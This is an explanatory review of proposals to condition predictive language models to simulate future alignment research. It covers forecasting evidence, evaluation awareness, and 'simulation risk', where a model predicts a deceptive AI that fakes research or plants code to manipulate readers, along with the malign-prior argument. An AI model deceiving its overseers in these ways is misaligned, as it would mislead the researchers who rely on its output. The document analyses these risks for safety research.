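Models have since improved quickly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. Contests on the platform Metaculus were less encouraging. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots trailed professional forecasters there by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

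In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several AI systems and superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several models with a pipeline that searches for current information. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

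Sources disagree on how far these results show that AIs match superforecasters. The superforecasters on ForecastBench last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects strongly to using the 2024 predictions as a baseline, though the company has a commercial interest in human superforecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, considers the AIs close to skilled humans but compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

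*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different objection, that a model can match human forecasters by copying them. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the market's current price, which summarises many people's forecasts. By 11 August 2026, 442 entrants with enough resolved questions had scored worse than that price, and none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of entrants tested. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest. Paleka and colleagues had warned of the same problem, though a model predicting events in an invented world would have no market price to copy.

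### What forecasting accuracy leaves untested

The forecasting results are good evidence that AI systems can reason about how events develop, but they don't show that a model would treat a document dated 2050 as genuine. Forecasting systems answer explicit questions about the future, often using recent news. A model that does this well could still continue the 2050 review as if it were an essay or a story.

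They also say little about counterfactual worlds. If c is an unusual condition and y is some later event, then

P(y) = P(y | c) × P(c) + P(y | not c) × P(not c)

Suppose a condition c has a probability of one in a million. Changing the model's estimate of P(y | c) from 0 to 1 would change its forecast of the outcome y by at most one millionth. A model could therefore have an excellent forecasting record and be completely wrong about what would follow from c. Nobody can score the estimate directly, because c almost never happens. Conditioning for alignment research relies on improbable conditions like this, such as a solution to the whole alignment problem appearing next month.

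Researchers can check conditional forecasts for more ordinary conditions, because some of those conditions come true. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed partly to misunderstand the concept. Experts told the blog that AIs had probably improved since then but were still worse at them than top superforecasters. A new benchmark may soon give a better measure, but even a perfect score would cover only conditions likely enough to come true sometimes. Conclusions about much stranger worlds would have to rest on an understanding of how the model generalises.

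### Getting the model to predict the future

Hubinger and colleagues thought developers could probably train models to predict the future even if models don't do so by default. One way is to present the training text in chronological order. Throughout training, the model would have been trained only on earlier text and would have to predict what came next, just as it would after training.

However, the next item in such a sequence usually comes only moments later. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model would train on either very short gaps or very few long ones. For example, thirty years of text contain thirty separate one-year gaps but only one thirty-year gap. Paleka and colleagues likewise argue that sorting events by date teaches a model to forecast only over short horizons. A user could chain short predictions together, but each would depend on the model's earlier output,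 and errors could build up.

Another remedy is to label every training document with its date and web address. An essay written in 2026 about life in 2050 would be labelled 2026, so labelling a prompt 2050 would make the model less likely to predict such an essay. Similarly, an Alignment Forum address would make it less likely to predict a parody from another site. Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested placing the labels at random points in the text, so that a user could insert the start of a label anywhere and see what date and source the model assigns to the passage.

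Older experiments give this some support. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) reports that putting dates before the training text helped a model memorise facts that change over time and improved its calibration about future changes. *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better* (2022) describes models trained on historical newspapers with the year before each fragment. One of them filled a gap before "Majesty's" with "her" when the year was 1860, which fits Queen Victoria's reign. Such models could also predict the year of a fragment from its text. However, these results only cover years that appear in the training data, which has no documents labelled 2050.

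A label is also just another observation, and it could be false. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit publicly to using only genuine labels in training. Users could still put false labels in prompts if the model predicts only what would appear in its training data. But if it has learned to predict any text that resembles its training data, that text includes prompts, and the model may learn that their labels are unreliable.

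Users can also add more observations to the prompt. To rule out an April Fools' joke, they might show the alignment textbook online on several days, first posted on a date other than 1 April, along with technical reviews and news reports. Hubinger and colleagues also suggested including cryptographically signed endorsements from alignment researchers. With enough evidence, they expected the chance of the model predicting a fiction to become a minor problem.

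But each addition makes the condition less probable, which conflicts with Lucassen's rule of choosing the broadest sufficient condition. It also makes the invented evidence easier to detect. For example, a user without a researcher's private key can't produce a valid signature for that researcher's endorsement, and a sufficiently capable model could detect the fake. The user could omit the details that are hard to fake and let the model fill them in, but their absence might itself suggest that the text is a prompt.

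Developers could filter the training data to remove whatever contradicts the condition, instead of putting the evidence in a prompt. The imagined world would then look ordinary to the model, unless the model learned to predict the filter.

### Recognising an invented observation

If a prompt is strange enough, it is more likely that someone wrote it to get a counterfactual prediction from a model than that the events it describes happened. Hubinger and colleagues doubted that users could hide the origin of such prompts from a capable model. They suggested using a second model to reject prompts it could distinguish from real text, but this works only if the second model is at least as good as the first at detecting them.

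Recent work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, gives some idea of how difficult the disguise would be. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Given one random prompt of each kind, a probe would therefore rank the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

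Larger models seem to be better at recognising when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability grew as a power law of model size in families including Llama, Gemma and Phi. Some models' outputs have also mentioned the possibility of a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests and often identified their exact purpose.

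This evidence is indirect. Test prompts may differ from ordinary requests in style, and a probe could detect that difference without the model representing anything as false. A carefully forged news article might also be much harder to detect than a standard test question. But the trend is bad for any method that relies on deceiving the model, because the models able to predict advanced research would also be the most likely to notice the forgery.

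People inside the predicted world might also suspect that they are being simulated. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if a company asked a model to simulate an interview with Bill Gates and based its business decisions on his answers, the simulated Gates might realise he was in a simulation and change his behaviour. They recommend conditions that would be plausible in real life, so that the people in them have no reason to be suspicious.

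A model's recognising that an observation is invented would matter less if it still predicted what its data source would show had the described events really happened. Hubinger and colleagues thought this quite plausible for invented observations, and they hoped for the same behaviour when a model reads its own writing. The evaluation-awareness results don't settle whether training produces such a model, because a model that recognises an invented observation might either continue it as a prompt or predict the world it describes.

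## Why an improbable condition can lead the model to predict a deceptive AI

Suppose the model does what its users hope, and predicts what its data source would show if an invented observation were real. It still has to infer what caused the observation. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning on an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the most likely explanation was two brilliant human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a computer. Similarly, a prompt that calls for research beyond what people are likely to produce makes an AI a more likely author, and that AI could be deceptive.

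For example, if a prompt shows a full solution to alignment appearing within a year, the model might predict that a deceptive AI published a false solution to manipulate its readers. Both a real solution within a year and a deceptive AI's false one are improbable, so the model's prediction depends on which is more likely. Lucassen and Hubinger use the term "simulation risk" for the risk that the sampled output is the model's prediction of what a deceptive AI would write.

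### The posterior odds

The argument uses three probabilities. The baseline probability m is the chance the model gives, before it reads the prompt, that a deceptive AI already exists. The natural probability x is the chance it gives the prompt's observation if no such AI is arranging events. The chance that such an AI would bring the observation about is s. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a deceptive AI is behind the observation o:

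P(AI | o) / P(no AI | o) = m/(1 − m) × s/x

The fraction m/(1 − m) is the odds before the prompt, and s/x is how many times more likely the observation is with the AI than from natural causes. If m is 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99. If a condition has a 10% chance of occurring naturally and the AI would be certain to bring it about, conditioning on it multiplies those odds by ten.

| m | x | s | Probability of a deceptive AI after the prompt |
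| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 100% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 100% | 91% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10% | 50% |

These are also the shares of samples the AI would have written, if we further assume that an AI able to arrange the observation would control the text that follows it.

The user may be quite sure that no such deceptive AI exists in her world. Lucassen and Hubinger assume this because, if one did exist, people would already have lost. But the model still assigns some probability to such an AI, and she can't rule it out in the prompt, because a prompt contains only observations, and a deceptive AI could have arranged those.

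Even if the training data contain no writing by a deceptive AI, m is above zero as long as the model assigns some probability to one existing. Hubinger and colleagues think that uncertainty about what other AI companies are doing could make m quite high by the time anyone builds a sufficiently powerful predictor. They expect models to predict superhuman deceptive AIs before any real ones appear, because each improbable condition raises the probability of a deceptive AI.

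The natural probability also depends on the model's estimates, not the user's. Suppose a user conditions on a nuclear war that she thinks is fairly likely, but the model has learned enough about international politics to assign it an extremely low probability. She would be taking a much larger risk than she realised. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model for its probabilities before conditioning, which should be possible for future events but much harder for alternative versions of the present.

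On the other hand, x covers every way the observation could arise naturally, including ones the user hasn't thought of. A model conditioned on unusually good alignment research might infer a world where the field started earlier or attracted more people. Hubinger and colleagues point out that such explanations would limit how improbable the condition is, and so how strange the predicted world becomes.

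### How improbable can a safe condition be?

The AI and natural causes are equally likely when the posterior odds equal 1, which happens at

x = s × m/(1 − m)

If s is 1 and m is small, this is almost exactly m. Hubinger and colleagues therefore warn against conditioning on anything less probable than the model's baseline, because the AI is then the likely source of the output.

An even chance of catastrophe is a very loose standard of safety, though. If the user will accept a probability of at most t, the condition needs

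x ≥ s × m/(1 − m) × (1 − t)/t

If m is 1%, s is 1 and t is 5%, the condition's natural probability must be at least 19%, which rules out most conditions worth asking for. If t is 1%, only a condition that was already certain would qualify, since the risk was 1% before the prompt. If m were one in a million, a 1% tolerance would allow conditions as rare as one in 10,000. So the method needs a model that assigns a far lower probability to an existing deceptive AI than to the events its users want to ask about.

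When s is 1, no condition can lower the probability of a deceptive AI below m, because s/x is never less than 1. This is true even of conditions meant to exclude AI from the predicted world, since an AI that already existed could fake them.

Splitting an improbable story into several prompts doesn't avoid the limit either. If a user starts a new run with a year of research that the model produced in the last one, the research appears overnight in the new prompt. Hubinger and colleagues observe that this is less likely than a year of research appearing over a year.

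### Why would an AI fake evidence for people in another world?

The weakest premise is that s is close to 1. It isn't obvious why an AI that exists only in the world the model predicts would bother to deceive the people reading the output in our world.

Lucassen and Hubinger imagine an AI that has secretly taken over its world and controls the resources of whole galaxies. It expects people elsewhere to use predictive models to search for worlds with a thousand years of good alignment research. So it has humans produce fake alignment research for a thousand years, which uses very little of its resources, and puts its own code in the results. Anyone who predicts that world and runs the code gives the AI influence over their own world.

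They mention three kinds of reasoning that might lead an AI to do this:

- It might suspect that its own world is a simulation, however realistic it seems, and try to influence whoever is running it.
- It might accept evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent should treat its own choices as evidence about what similar agents choose elsewhere, and cooperate with them on that basis.
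- It might pay up in a counterfactual mugging. In this thought experiment, a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for money when it lands tails. Had it landed heads, the predictor would have given you far more, but only if it expected you to pay on tails. An AI that would pay might also bear the cost of faking research in a world where it exists to gain influence in one where it doesn't.

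An AI that cares only about its own world and is confident that this world is real has none of these reasons. Hubinger and colleagues accept that some deceptive AIs won't care about fooling us, but argue that the danger remains as long as others do and the model's predictions reflect this. That is true, but the proportion matters. If only one deceptive AI in a hundred would fake the evidence, s is at most 1%, and the break-even value of x falls to a hundredth of what it was. Hubinger and colleagues make the same adjustment in a footnote.

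A deceptive AI that still depends on people might also fake research for a more ordinary reason, publishing an impressive but subtly flawed alignment paper to win the trust of people in its own world. An accurate prediction of that paper would be just as flawed in our world. This makes s higher for a condition like an acclaimed solution to alignment, which such an AI has an obvious reason to fake, than for one like a mild winter.

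An aligned AI might also fake evidence to send useful research to worlds that need it. Lucassen and Hubinger list this possibility among their open questions and don't estimate whether it would help enough to matter.

### Choosing the condition at random

Even an AI with a motive to fake the condition can do so only if it expects people to look for it. In a comment on Lucassen and Hubinger's post, Jermyn pointed out how much the argument depends on the AI guessing the condition correctly. If x is the condition's probability without a deceptive AI, and a deceptive AI guesses the condition with probability p, then the odds of a deceptive AI change by a factor of p/x instead of 1/x, which could be less than 1.

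Jermyn thought users could make guessing harder. They might list ten equally good strategies and pick one at random, so even an AI that knew the list would guess right at most one time in ten. Or perhaps any of a thousand weather patterns would push the predicted world's politics in a useful direction, and users could choose one of those.

Lucassen replied with a small example. Conditioning on a helpful event with a natural probability of 1/4 raises the odds of a deceptive AI fourfold. If there are four such events and the user picks one at random, the AI's chance of having faked the right one is also 1/4, so the odds don't change. But the AI could fake all four events at once unless they are mutually exclusive, and if they are, one of them was certain to happen anyway because their probabilities add up to 1. The user therefore gains nothing by conditioning.

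If each event has a probability of only 1/8, picking one at random doubles the odds, since 1/4 divided by 1/8 is 2. Conditioning on "one of these four happens" has a natural probability of 1/2 and also doubles the odds. More generally, with k exclusive events of probability x each,

(1/k) / x = 1 / (kx)

The left side is the update from a random choice and the right side is the update from conditioning on the whole list. They are equal, so in this example randomising has no advantage over a broader condition. Jermyn accepted the point, though Lucassen didn't rule out that randomising might help in more complicated cases.

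### Can a model weaker than the AI it predicts cause harm?

A model of roughly human ability can't reproduce what a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would write, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that the model's best guess could still be dangerous. The model only needs to understand that such AIs could exist and might try to do harm, which people already understand. They compare the model to a human alignment researcher who does her best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. Nobody should trust her advice, and hundreds of people like her might threaten humanity's survival.

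The model also doesn't need to work out how the AI faked the evidence to predict that the AI would succeed. A weak model can therefore assign a high value to s, just as a poor chess player who can't predict a grandmaster's moves can still be confident that the grandmaster will win.

But the comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the assumption in Lucassen and Hubinger's calculations that people lose immediately if a single output is manipulated. Hubinger and colleagues similarly assume that looking at such an output is always fatal. This is a sensible worst case for a model that can closely imitate a superintelligence. A model at the level of a dishonest human researcher would write something more like a paper with a hidden flaw. Reviewers might find the flaw, and the paper would do little harm unless somebody relied on it. The danger grows with the model's ability and with how much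 people trust its output.

### Would machine-checked proofs make the output safe?

One response is to accept that a deceptive AI might be the author and restrict what it can write. For example, users could accept only mathematical proofs that a computer can check, since the truth of a theorem doesn't depend on who proved it.

This works best when the user writes down the theorem in advance, runs her own proof checker and never reads the proof. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn also proposed sampling several versions of the same work from slightly different scenarios and comparing them. That should catch obvious mistakes, but the user has to read the versions to compare them, and a skilled manipulator might have written some of them.

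Hubinger and colleagues doubt that proofs will solve the problem. People know how to formally verify almost none of what they want from a powerful AI, and any proof checker may have weaknesses that a clever enough author could exploit, especially if a person also sees the output. A proof also guarantees only the exact statement it proves. If a deceptive author supplied both a definition of "aligned" and a proof that some design meets it, the proof could be valid even if the definition left out something important. Proof checking could make it fairly safe to ask for an answer to an open problem in number theory, but much of alignment research is finding the right definitions.

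### When the model suspects that its data are simulated

So far, the deceptive AI has been part of the predicted world. The model might instead treat its data as coming from a computer simulation that somebody else controls, which Hubinger and colleagues call anthropic capture. It might then predict, for example, that the people running the simulation are about to alter the simulated world. A future AI could make the model predict nearly anything by running such simulations.

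Even without an unusual prompt, the model may assign a higher probability to being in a simulation than to being in the real world if it predicts that a future AI will run a great many simulations of it to influence its predictions. An improbable condition could also raise that probability. Suppose a prompt reports that a true random number generator produced exactly the number its users needed. That coincidence is unlikely in reality but easy to arrange in a simulation.

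The probability of being in a simulation therefore sets another lower limit on x. Users have even fewer ways around this limit because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, anything users could put in a prompt could also happen in a simulation. Users could choose more probable conditions to make a simulation a less likely explanation, but they would lose some of the control that conditioning was meant to provide.

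Whether the problem arises depends on how the model represents its data source. A model that has learned to predict one particular physical process, such as the collection of text from the internet, wouldn't be expected to predict what simulated copies of that process would show. A model that infers where its data comes from might include simulations among the possible sources. Considering simulations doesn't improve performance in training, so the model may never learn to do it. But if it learns a very general method of searching for explanations, it could consider them anyway. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that people would probably need to inspect the model's internals to be confident that it had learned a fixed data source.

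### The malign universal prior

This worry has its roots in an argument that Paul Christiano published in 2016 about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no computer can fully carry out. The method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and predicts what those programs would output next. It gives shorter programs more weight:

weight = 2^(−length in bits)

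Theorists call this weighting the universal prior. Christiano argued that it may be malign, meaning that some heavily weighted programs contain agents who would use the programs' predictions to manipulate us.

A short program can describe a whole universe. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules but can produce rich patterns. Intelligent beings might evolve in such a universe and realise that someone elsewhere was using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could output exactly the data this person had seen so far, then change what came next at a moment that mattered to them.

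For this to work, their program has to compete with the one that describes our universe honestly. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) calls our universe Predictoria and theirs Adversaria. The honest program needs Predictoria's laws of physics and directions to the place where the predictor collects its data. The malign program needs Adversaria's laws and directions to one of its simulations. Adversaria's inhabitants would simulate only places where someone makes important decisions, so the directions could be shorter than those needed to locate a sensor on an inhabited planet among all of Predictoria's stars and dust clouds. If the malign program were ten bits shorter, it would have 1,024 times the weight.

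Wyeth now thinks this is a flaw in Solomonoff induction, because Solomonoff induction doesn't account for running on a computer inside the universe it predicts. It therefore assigns too low a probability to its own position, which gives the Adversaria hypothesis too much weight. He used to think that if a perfect reasoner would take seriously the possibility of being in Adversaria's simulation, people should too.

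However, he notes that the argument requires Adversaria to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly and have an enormous amount of computing power. Its inhabitants must also care a great deal about influencing other universes, which he suspects may be a philosophical mistake. Even then, Adversaria's program loses weight every time an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

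The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a different objection in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). No computer can calculate the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't calculate it either, or simulate anyone who uses it. The beings could simulate only practical predictors, which give more weight to programs that answer quickly. A program that simulates a universe full of irrelevant galaxies is extremely slow, so a practical predictor would give it little weight.

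A commenter replied that influencing a decision doesn't require reproducing it. For example, an expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will choose whom to trust, and exploit that, without simulating the government and the other nine experts. The commenter also defended studying the idealised case first and correcting for practical limits later. nostalgebraist answered that some idealisations leave out what determines the result. For example, a theory that ignores the very thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing gets the forces on the wing badly wrong.

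Another commenter, replying to Wyeth, proposed a version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Such a predictor's total error has a provable limit. But, as someone else responded, that limit doesn't rule out a program that predicts accurately for years and then makes one decisive false prediction, or one that is wrong only about hypothetical situations that are unlikely to arise. The second possibility is particularly relevant here because conditioning relies on predictions about such situations.

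David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the worry doesn't depend on the universal prior and that a more general argument can replace the one about Solomonoff induction.

It is unclear how much of this applies to trained networks. A commenter on Jermyn's 2022 post cited the universal prior as a reason to avoid improbable conditions. The reply was that a language model's prior comes from its training data and has no particular preference for short programs. This weakens the argument about simple universes full of manipulators, but not the posterior-odds argument, which works for any prior that assigns some probability to a deceptive AI.

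### Simulating a plan or carrying it out

Simulation risk matters only in comparison with the alternatives. If people already have a plan for solving alignment, they could carry it out themselves, or they could prompt a model with a world where the plan succeeded and copy the result. Lucassen and Hubinger work out when each option is better.

Let n be the probability that a simulation with no conditions is free of deceptive AI, and c the natural probability that the plan succeeds. Conditioning on success keeps all of the manipulated worlds, since the AI is certain to fake success, but only a fraction c of the natural ones. The probability of a natural world is then

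nc / (nc + 1 − n)

This is the earlier formula with n = 1 − m, x = c and s = 1. Simulation is better if this probability exceeds c, the chance of success from carrying out the plan. Dividing both sides by c and rearranging gives

c < 2 − 1/n

For example, if n is 0.99 and the plan has a 1% chance of working, simulation gives a natural result about 50% of the time. With n at 0.99, simulation is better than carrying out the plan if the plan has less than about a 99% chance of success. This threshold is 89% when n is 0.9 and 33% when n is 0.6. If n is 0.5 or less, simulation is never better. In 2022, Lucassen and Hubinger thought n was probably high enough, and existing plans poor enough, to favour simulation.

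The result depends on strong assumptions. First, every natural simulation must lead to success and every manipulated one to total defeat. The comparison also treats a plan that fails in reality as no better than a manipulated output. If people could recover from a failed plan and try again, carrying it out would look much better than it does in the formula. Finally, the plan's benefits must fit into text. A simulation can produce a technical paper, but it can't bring a political agreement or a researcher's experience into our world. On the other hand, a plan that finds a solution too late for anyone to use is useless in reality but still useful in a simulation, because the user only needs the written solution.

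Lucassen and Hubinger also give a general rule for comparing a simulation with any other strategy. Never condition on an event whose probability is below

odds of a deceptive AI × odds of success with the other strategy

If m is 1% and the alternative has an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1, the condition needs a natural probability of at least 4%. If the alternative has only a 10% chance, conditions with a probability as low as about 0.1% could be worthwhile. The more desperate people are, the more simulation risk they should accept. Lucassen and Hubinger don't recommend going near the limit, because that would take extraordinary confidence in the estimates.

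A plan with several steps allows mixtures. In their example, an easy step succeeds 90% of the time and an independent hard step succeeds 10% of the time. With n at 0.9, their formulas give these chances of overall success:

| Approach | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Carry out both steps | 9.0% |
| Simulate the easy step, carry out the hard one | 8.9% |
| Carry out the easy step, simulate the hard one | 42.6% |
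| Simulate the steps separately | 42.2% |
| Simulate both steps together | 44.8% |

Simulating both steps together always beats simulating only one. Adding the easy step to the condition makes it slightly less probable, but carrying out that step in reality risks failure directly. If both steps are very unlikely to succeed, separate simulations do better because each uses a less improbable condition. When each step has a 1% chance of success, separate simulations succeed about 0.7% of the time and a joint simulation about 0.09%.

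Time pressure can also justify a simulation. Lucassen and Hubinger suppose that a solution to alignment will take 35 years on average and that AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability) will arrive in 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two times are independent and normally distributed, the solution comes first about 8% of the time. A simulation that saved ten years of work would raise this to 50%, so it would be worth running if a natural result were more than about 16% likely.

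The risk from running many simulations depends on how the model's uncertainty compares with the user's. If each run independently had a 1% chance of a manipulated output, a hundred runs would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. But suppose the model assigns a probability near 0 or 1 to a deceptive AI existing, and the user doesn't know which. Then either nearly every run is manipulated or hardly any is, and extra runs add little danger. Lucassen and Hubinger warn that an AI could hide its traces on the internet, which would leave the model uncertain and make extra runs riskier because they would be more independent.

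## Simulating long periods of human research

The most ambitious use of conditioning would save far more than ten years. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn described "Patient Research", in which the model predicts a textbook from a civilisation that has spent two thousand years on alignment. The textbook's authors are human, so the user doesn't have to decide whether to trust a superhuman Alice.

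### The textbook from the year 4000

The prompt is a list of observations in order of date:

1. In 2000, humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances, software that performs optimisation gets the same scrutiny as software that flies aircraft, and computers can run only programs that an authority has approved and signed.
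2. Humanity also agrees to spend 2% of GDP on the alignment problem.
3. These arrangements last for two thousand years. Some people break the ban, but nobody builds a system with human-level ability in any area that a given benchmark covers.
4. In 4000, researchers announce that they have solved alignment. They publish a textbook with proofs that its methods produce aligned superhuman AI.
5. Over the next hundred years, engineers build proof-checking machines under strict supervision and use them to verify the book. Researchers who had no part in writing it read it and confirm its contents as well as they can.

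The prompt ends by introducing the contents of the textbook, and the model continues from there.

Jermyn acknowledged that this prompt describes an improbable world, because nobody knows how to describe a probable one in so much detail. He didn't think a solution to alignment was necessarily improbable. He also worried that two thousand years might be too short to solve alignment, in which case the most likely world that fits the prompt could be one where the researchers are confused or somebody did build an AI. He proposed comparing several textbooks sampled from worlds with different timelines, budgets and restrictions. This wouldn't expose a mistake caused by a gap in the model's own understanding, because every textbook would contain the same mistake.

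The proposal assumes a model that predicts well under any condition. Such a model could write a paper containing new mathematics, or report the result of a chemistry experiment that nobody has done. Jermyn was uneasy about relying so heavily on this assumption. He wrote that most of the exciting uses become much less plausible if the model fails under unusual conditions or can't handle long periods.

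### What would the model have to work out?

A prompt can state that two thousand years of research took place, but the model still has to produce the results. It can't write down a correct proof without finding one, however long the imaginary author spent looking. The prompt can only affect which of its abilities the model uses. For example, a model that can prove a theorem might fail to do so while predicting a weak student's homework and succeed while predicting a verified textbook. Hubinger and colleagues accept this limit, since their method requires the model to have the ability already.

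A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it can do more if it writes out intermediate steps, which add computation and divide a hard prediction into easier ones. For Patient Research, this might mean predicting the papers, disputes and failed attempts that led to the textbook before predicting the textbook itself.

A commenter on Jermyn's post doubted that the model would simulate anything. AlphaFold, for example, is an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. Jermyn replied that he was using "simulation" loosely and meant only that the model would predict observations as if they came from a simulation.

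The commenter then asked why the long history would make the answer safer than requesting an alignment textbook with proofs. In the same discussion, Jermyn answered a similar question by saying that a predictor won't necessarily answer questions truthfully, because it only predicts what comes next. This explains why a plain request might fail, but not why the history would help. The history helps if it leads the model to predict a textbook written by careful human researchers, which will happen only if the model treats the history as likely to be real.

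The commenter also asked how much detail the model would need, from economies down to people, cells or molecules. Jermyn imagined a model with a detailed understanding of human thought and a rough understanding of the physical world, which would include the fragility of bodies but not individual cells. That may be enough for an argument a person could work out at a desk, but it is less likely to be enough for research that depends on experiments or long calculations. A reply elsewhere in the comments pointed out that a simulation with limited computing power can't convincingly fake the output of a supercomputer. If the imaginary researchers spent decades on a calculation, the model would have to guess the result.

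### Cost and accumulating errors

The same commenter thought that even one faithful simulation might take an astronomical amount of computation, and that an unreliable simulator would have to run several. Jermyn thought it plausible that models capable of sophisticated simulation, with enormous computing power, would exist before AI became a serious threat. In a later discussion, he argued that the computation required should grow more slowly than the length of the period. A model that simulates one step at a time needs twice the computation for twice the period, but a cleverer one can take shortcuts. He was not confident that such a model would arrive before a dangerous one.

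Errors may be harder to control than cost. As an invented example, suppose each simulated year has a 0.1% chance of an error that ruins all the research after it. A five-year run then avoids such errors 99.5% of the time, but a 2,000-year run does so only 13.5% of the time.

An error matters only if it makes the research worse or brings a deceptive AI into the story, so giving a king the wrong name does no harm. The commenter had objected that a long simulation would diverge from what was really likely to happen, but this imaginary world has no real history for the model to get wrong.

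### Evidence from simulated people and societies

Nobody has tested a simulation of even one century of research. But researchers have built many smaller simulations in which language models play the people, and have compared some of them with real records.

In *SocioVerse2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) simulated where people live in Chicago. They represented the city's residents by 19,235 weighted households, moved 15% of them to random places, and had a language model decide over 15 steps which households would move and where. A standard index of segregation, on which 1 means complete separation, was 0.835 for Black and White residents in the 2010 census. The random moves lowered it to 0.716, and the simulation raised it to 0.782. A simple rule, under which households move when too few neighbours share their race, reached 0.788. The language model did better than the other rules at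 matching several groups at once, but its instructions included each type of household's preferences, which the researchers had taken from published studies.

This run took about 275,000 calls to the language model, even though similar households shared calls. If each step were a month, two thousand years at the same rate would take about 440 million calls and 590 billion tokens, and would simulate only one city's housing decisions, not research. These figures show why shortcuts would be necessary, though they aren't an estimate for Patient Research, because a single model predicting a textbook wouldn't need to simulate every household.

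Zhang and colleagues also simulated 300 manufacturing firms to predict a monthly American index of factory activity. The test covered the 32 months after the language model's stated knowledge cutoff, so the results should not have been in the model's training data.

| Method | Average error, in index points | Correct direction of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated firms | 0.892 | 58.6% |
| Market consensus | 0.922 | 51.7% |
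| Assume no change | 0.894 | makes no prediction |

The simulated firms were barely more accurate than assuming nothing would change, even though they received fresh news and economic data every month. Another of the group's simulations, which predicted consumer confidence, blended each forecast with the previous month's official figure. Removing that step in a separate American test raised the average error from 1.36 to 2.53. A simulated civilisation would have no real data to correct it after its first day. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that "what if" experiments are the most valuable use of such simulations but are inherently hard to validate, because the events never happened.

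A simulation can also match people's overall behavior while getting individuals wrong. In *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 43 hours of life in a shared office with 11 cameras. They then simulated eight-hour days for the five people they had observed most, comparing six ways of describing each person to the model. Giving the model statistics on what people did at each time of day, and what they did next, brought the overall pattern of activities closest to reality. But it also broke the simulated days into too many short episodes and made each person's days too alike. Cheng and colleagues also cite a finding that simulations of people's long-term online activity drift towards a cheerful "average person". This would be a particular problem for simulated research if progress depends on a few unusual people.

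In simulations of public opinion, errors can reinforce one another. Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation*, examined simulators that keep a running summary of the public mood and have each simulated person react to it. Suppose people lean towards the majority view by an amount η at each step, and the summary is wrong by at most ε. Once outside news stops arriving,

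expected growth of the majority per step ≥ η − ε

With η at 2 percentage points and ε at half a point, a 55% majority would be expected to grow to at least 85% after twenty steps if the lean stayed that strong. Reversals of opinion become rare, and a simulated research field with this flaw would settle on whatever most of its members believed at the start.

Their own system, M²Sim, also tracks individual opinions and trains on predictions several steps ahead. The group measured error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution of opinions matches the real one. Over long runs, M²Sim reduced this error from 1.2490 to 0.3089, and it stayed stable for up to 40,000 interactions, compared with about 300 for the earlier system. This suggests that at least some of the drift can be corrected, but the correction relied on records of how real debates unfolded, and no such records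 exist for centuries of alignment research.

Two more general papers describe how longer runs may go wrong. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) hypothesizes that simulated people keep to their roles at first, then recall disconnected fragments of their past, and finally build new memories on summaries of earlier summaries. It proposes measuring a half-life, the number of steps until a character's fidelity to its role falls by half. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that researchers could mistake such drift for a real social change. In Patient Research, a user could similarly mistake a character's drift for a scientist's change of mind.

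Unlike the predictor that Jermyn imagined, these systems give many separate instructions to models that have usually had chat training, and the way the systems store memories can cause errors that a single predictor wouldn't make. They are still the closest available tests, but the longest comparisons with real data cover a few years, with regular corrections.

### Five years instead of two thousand

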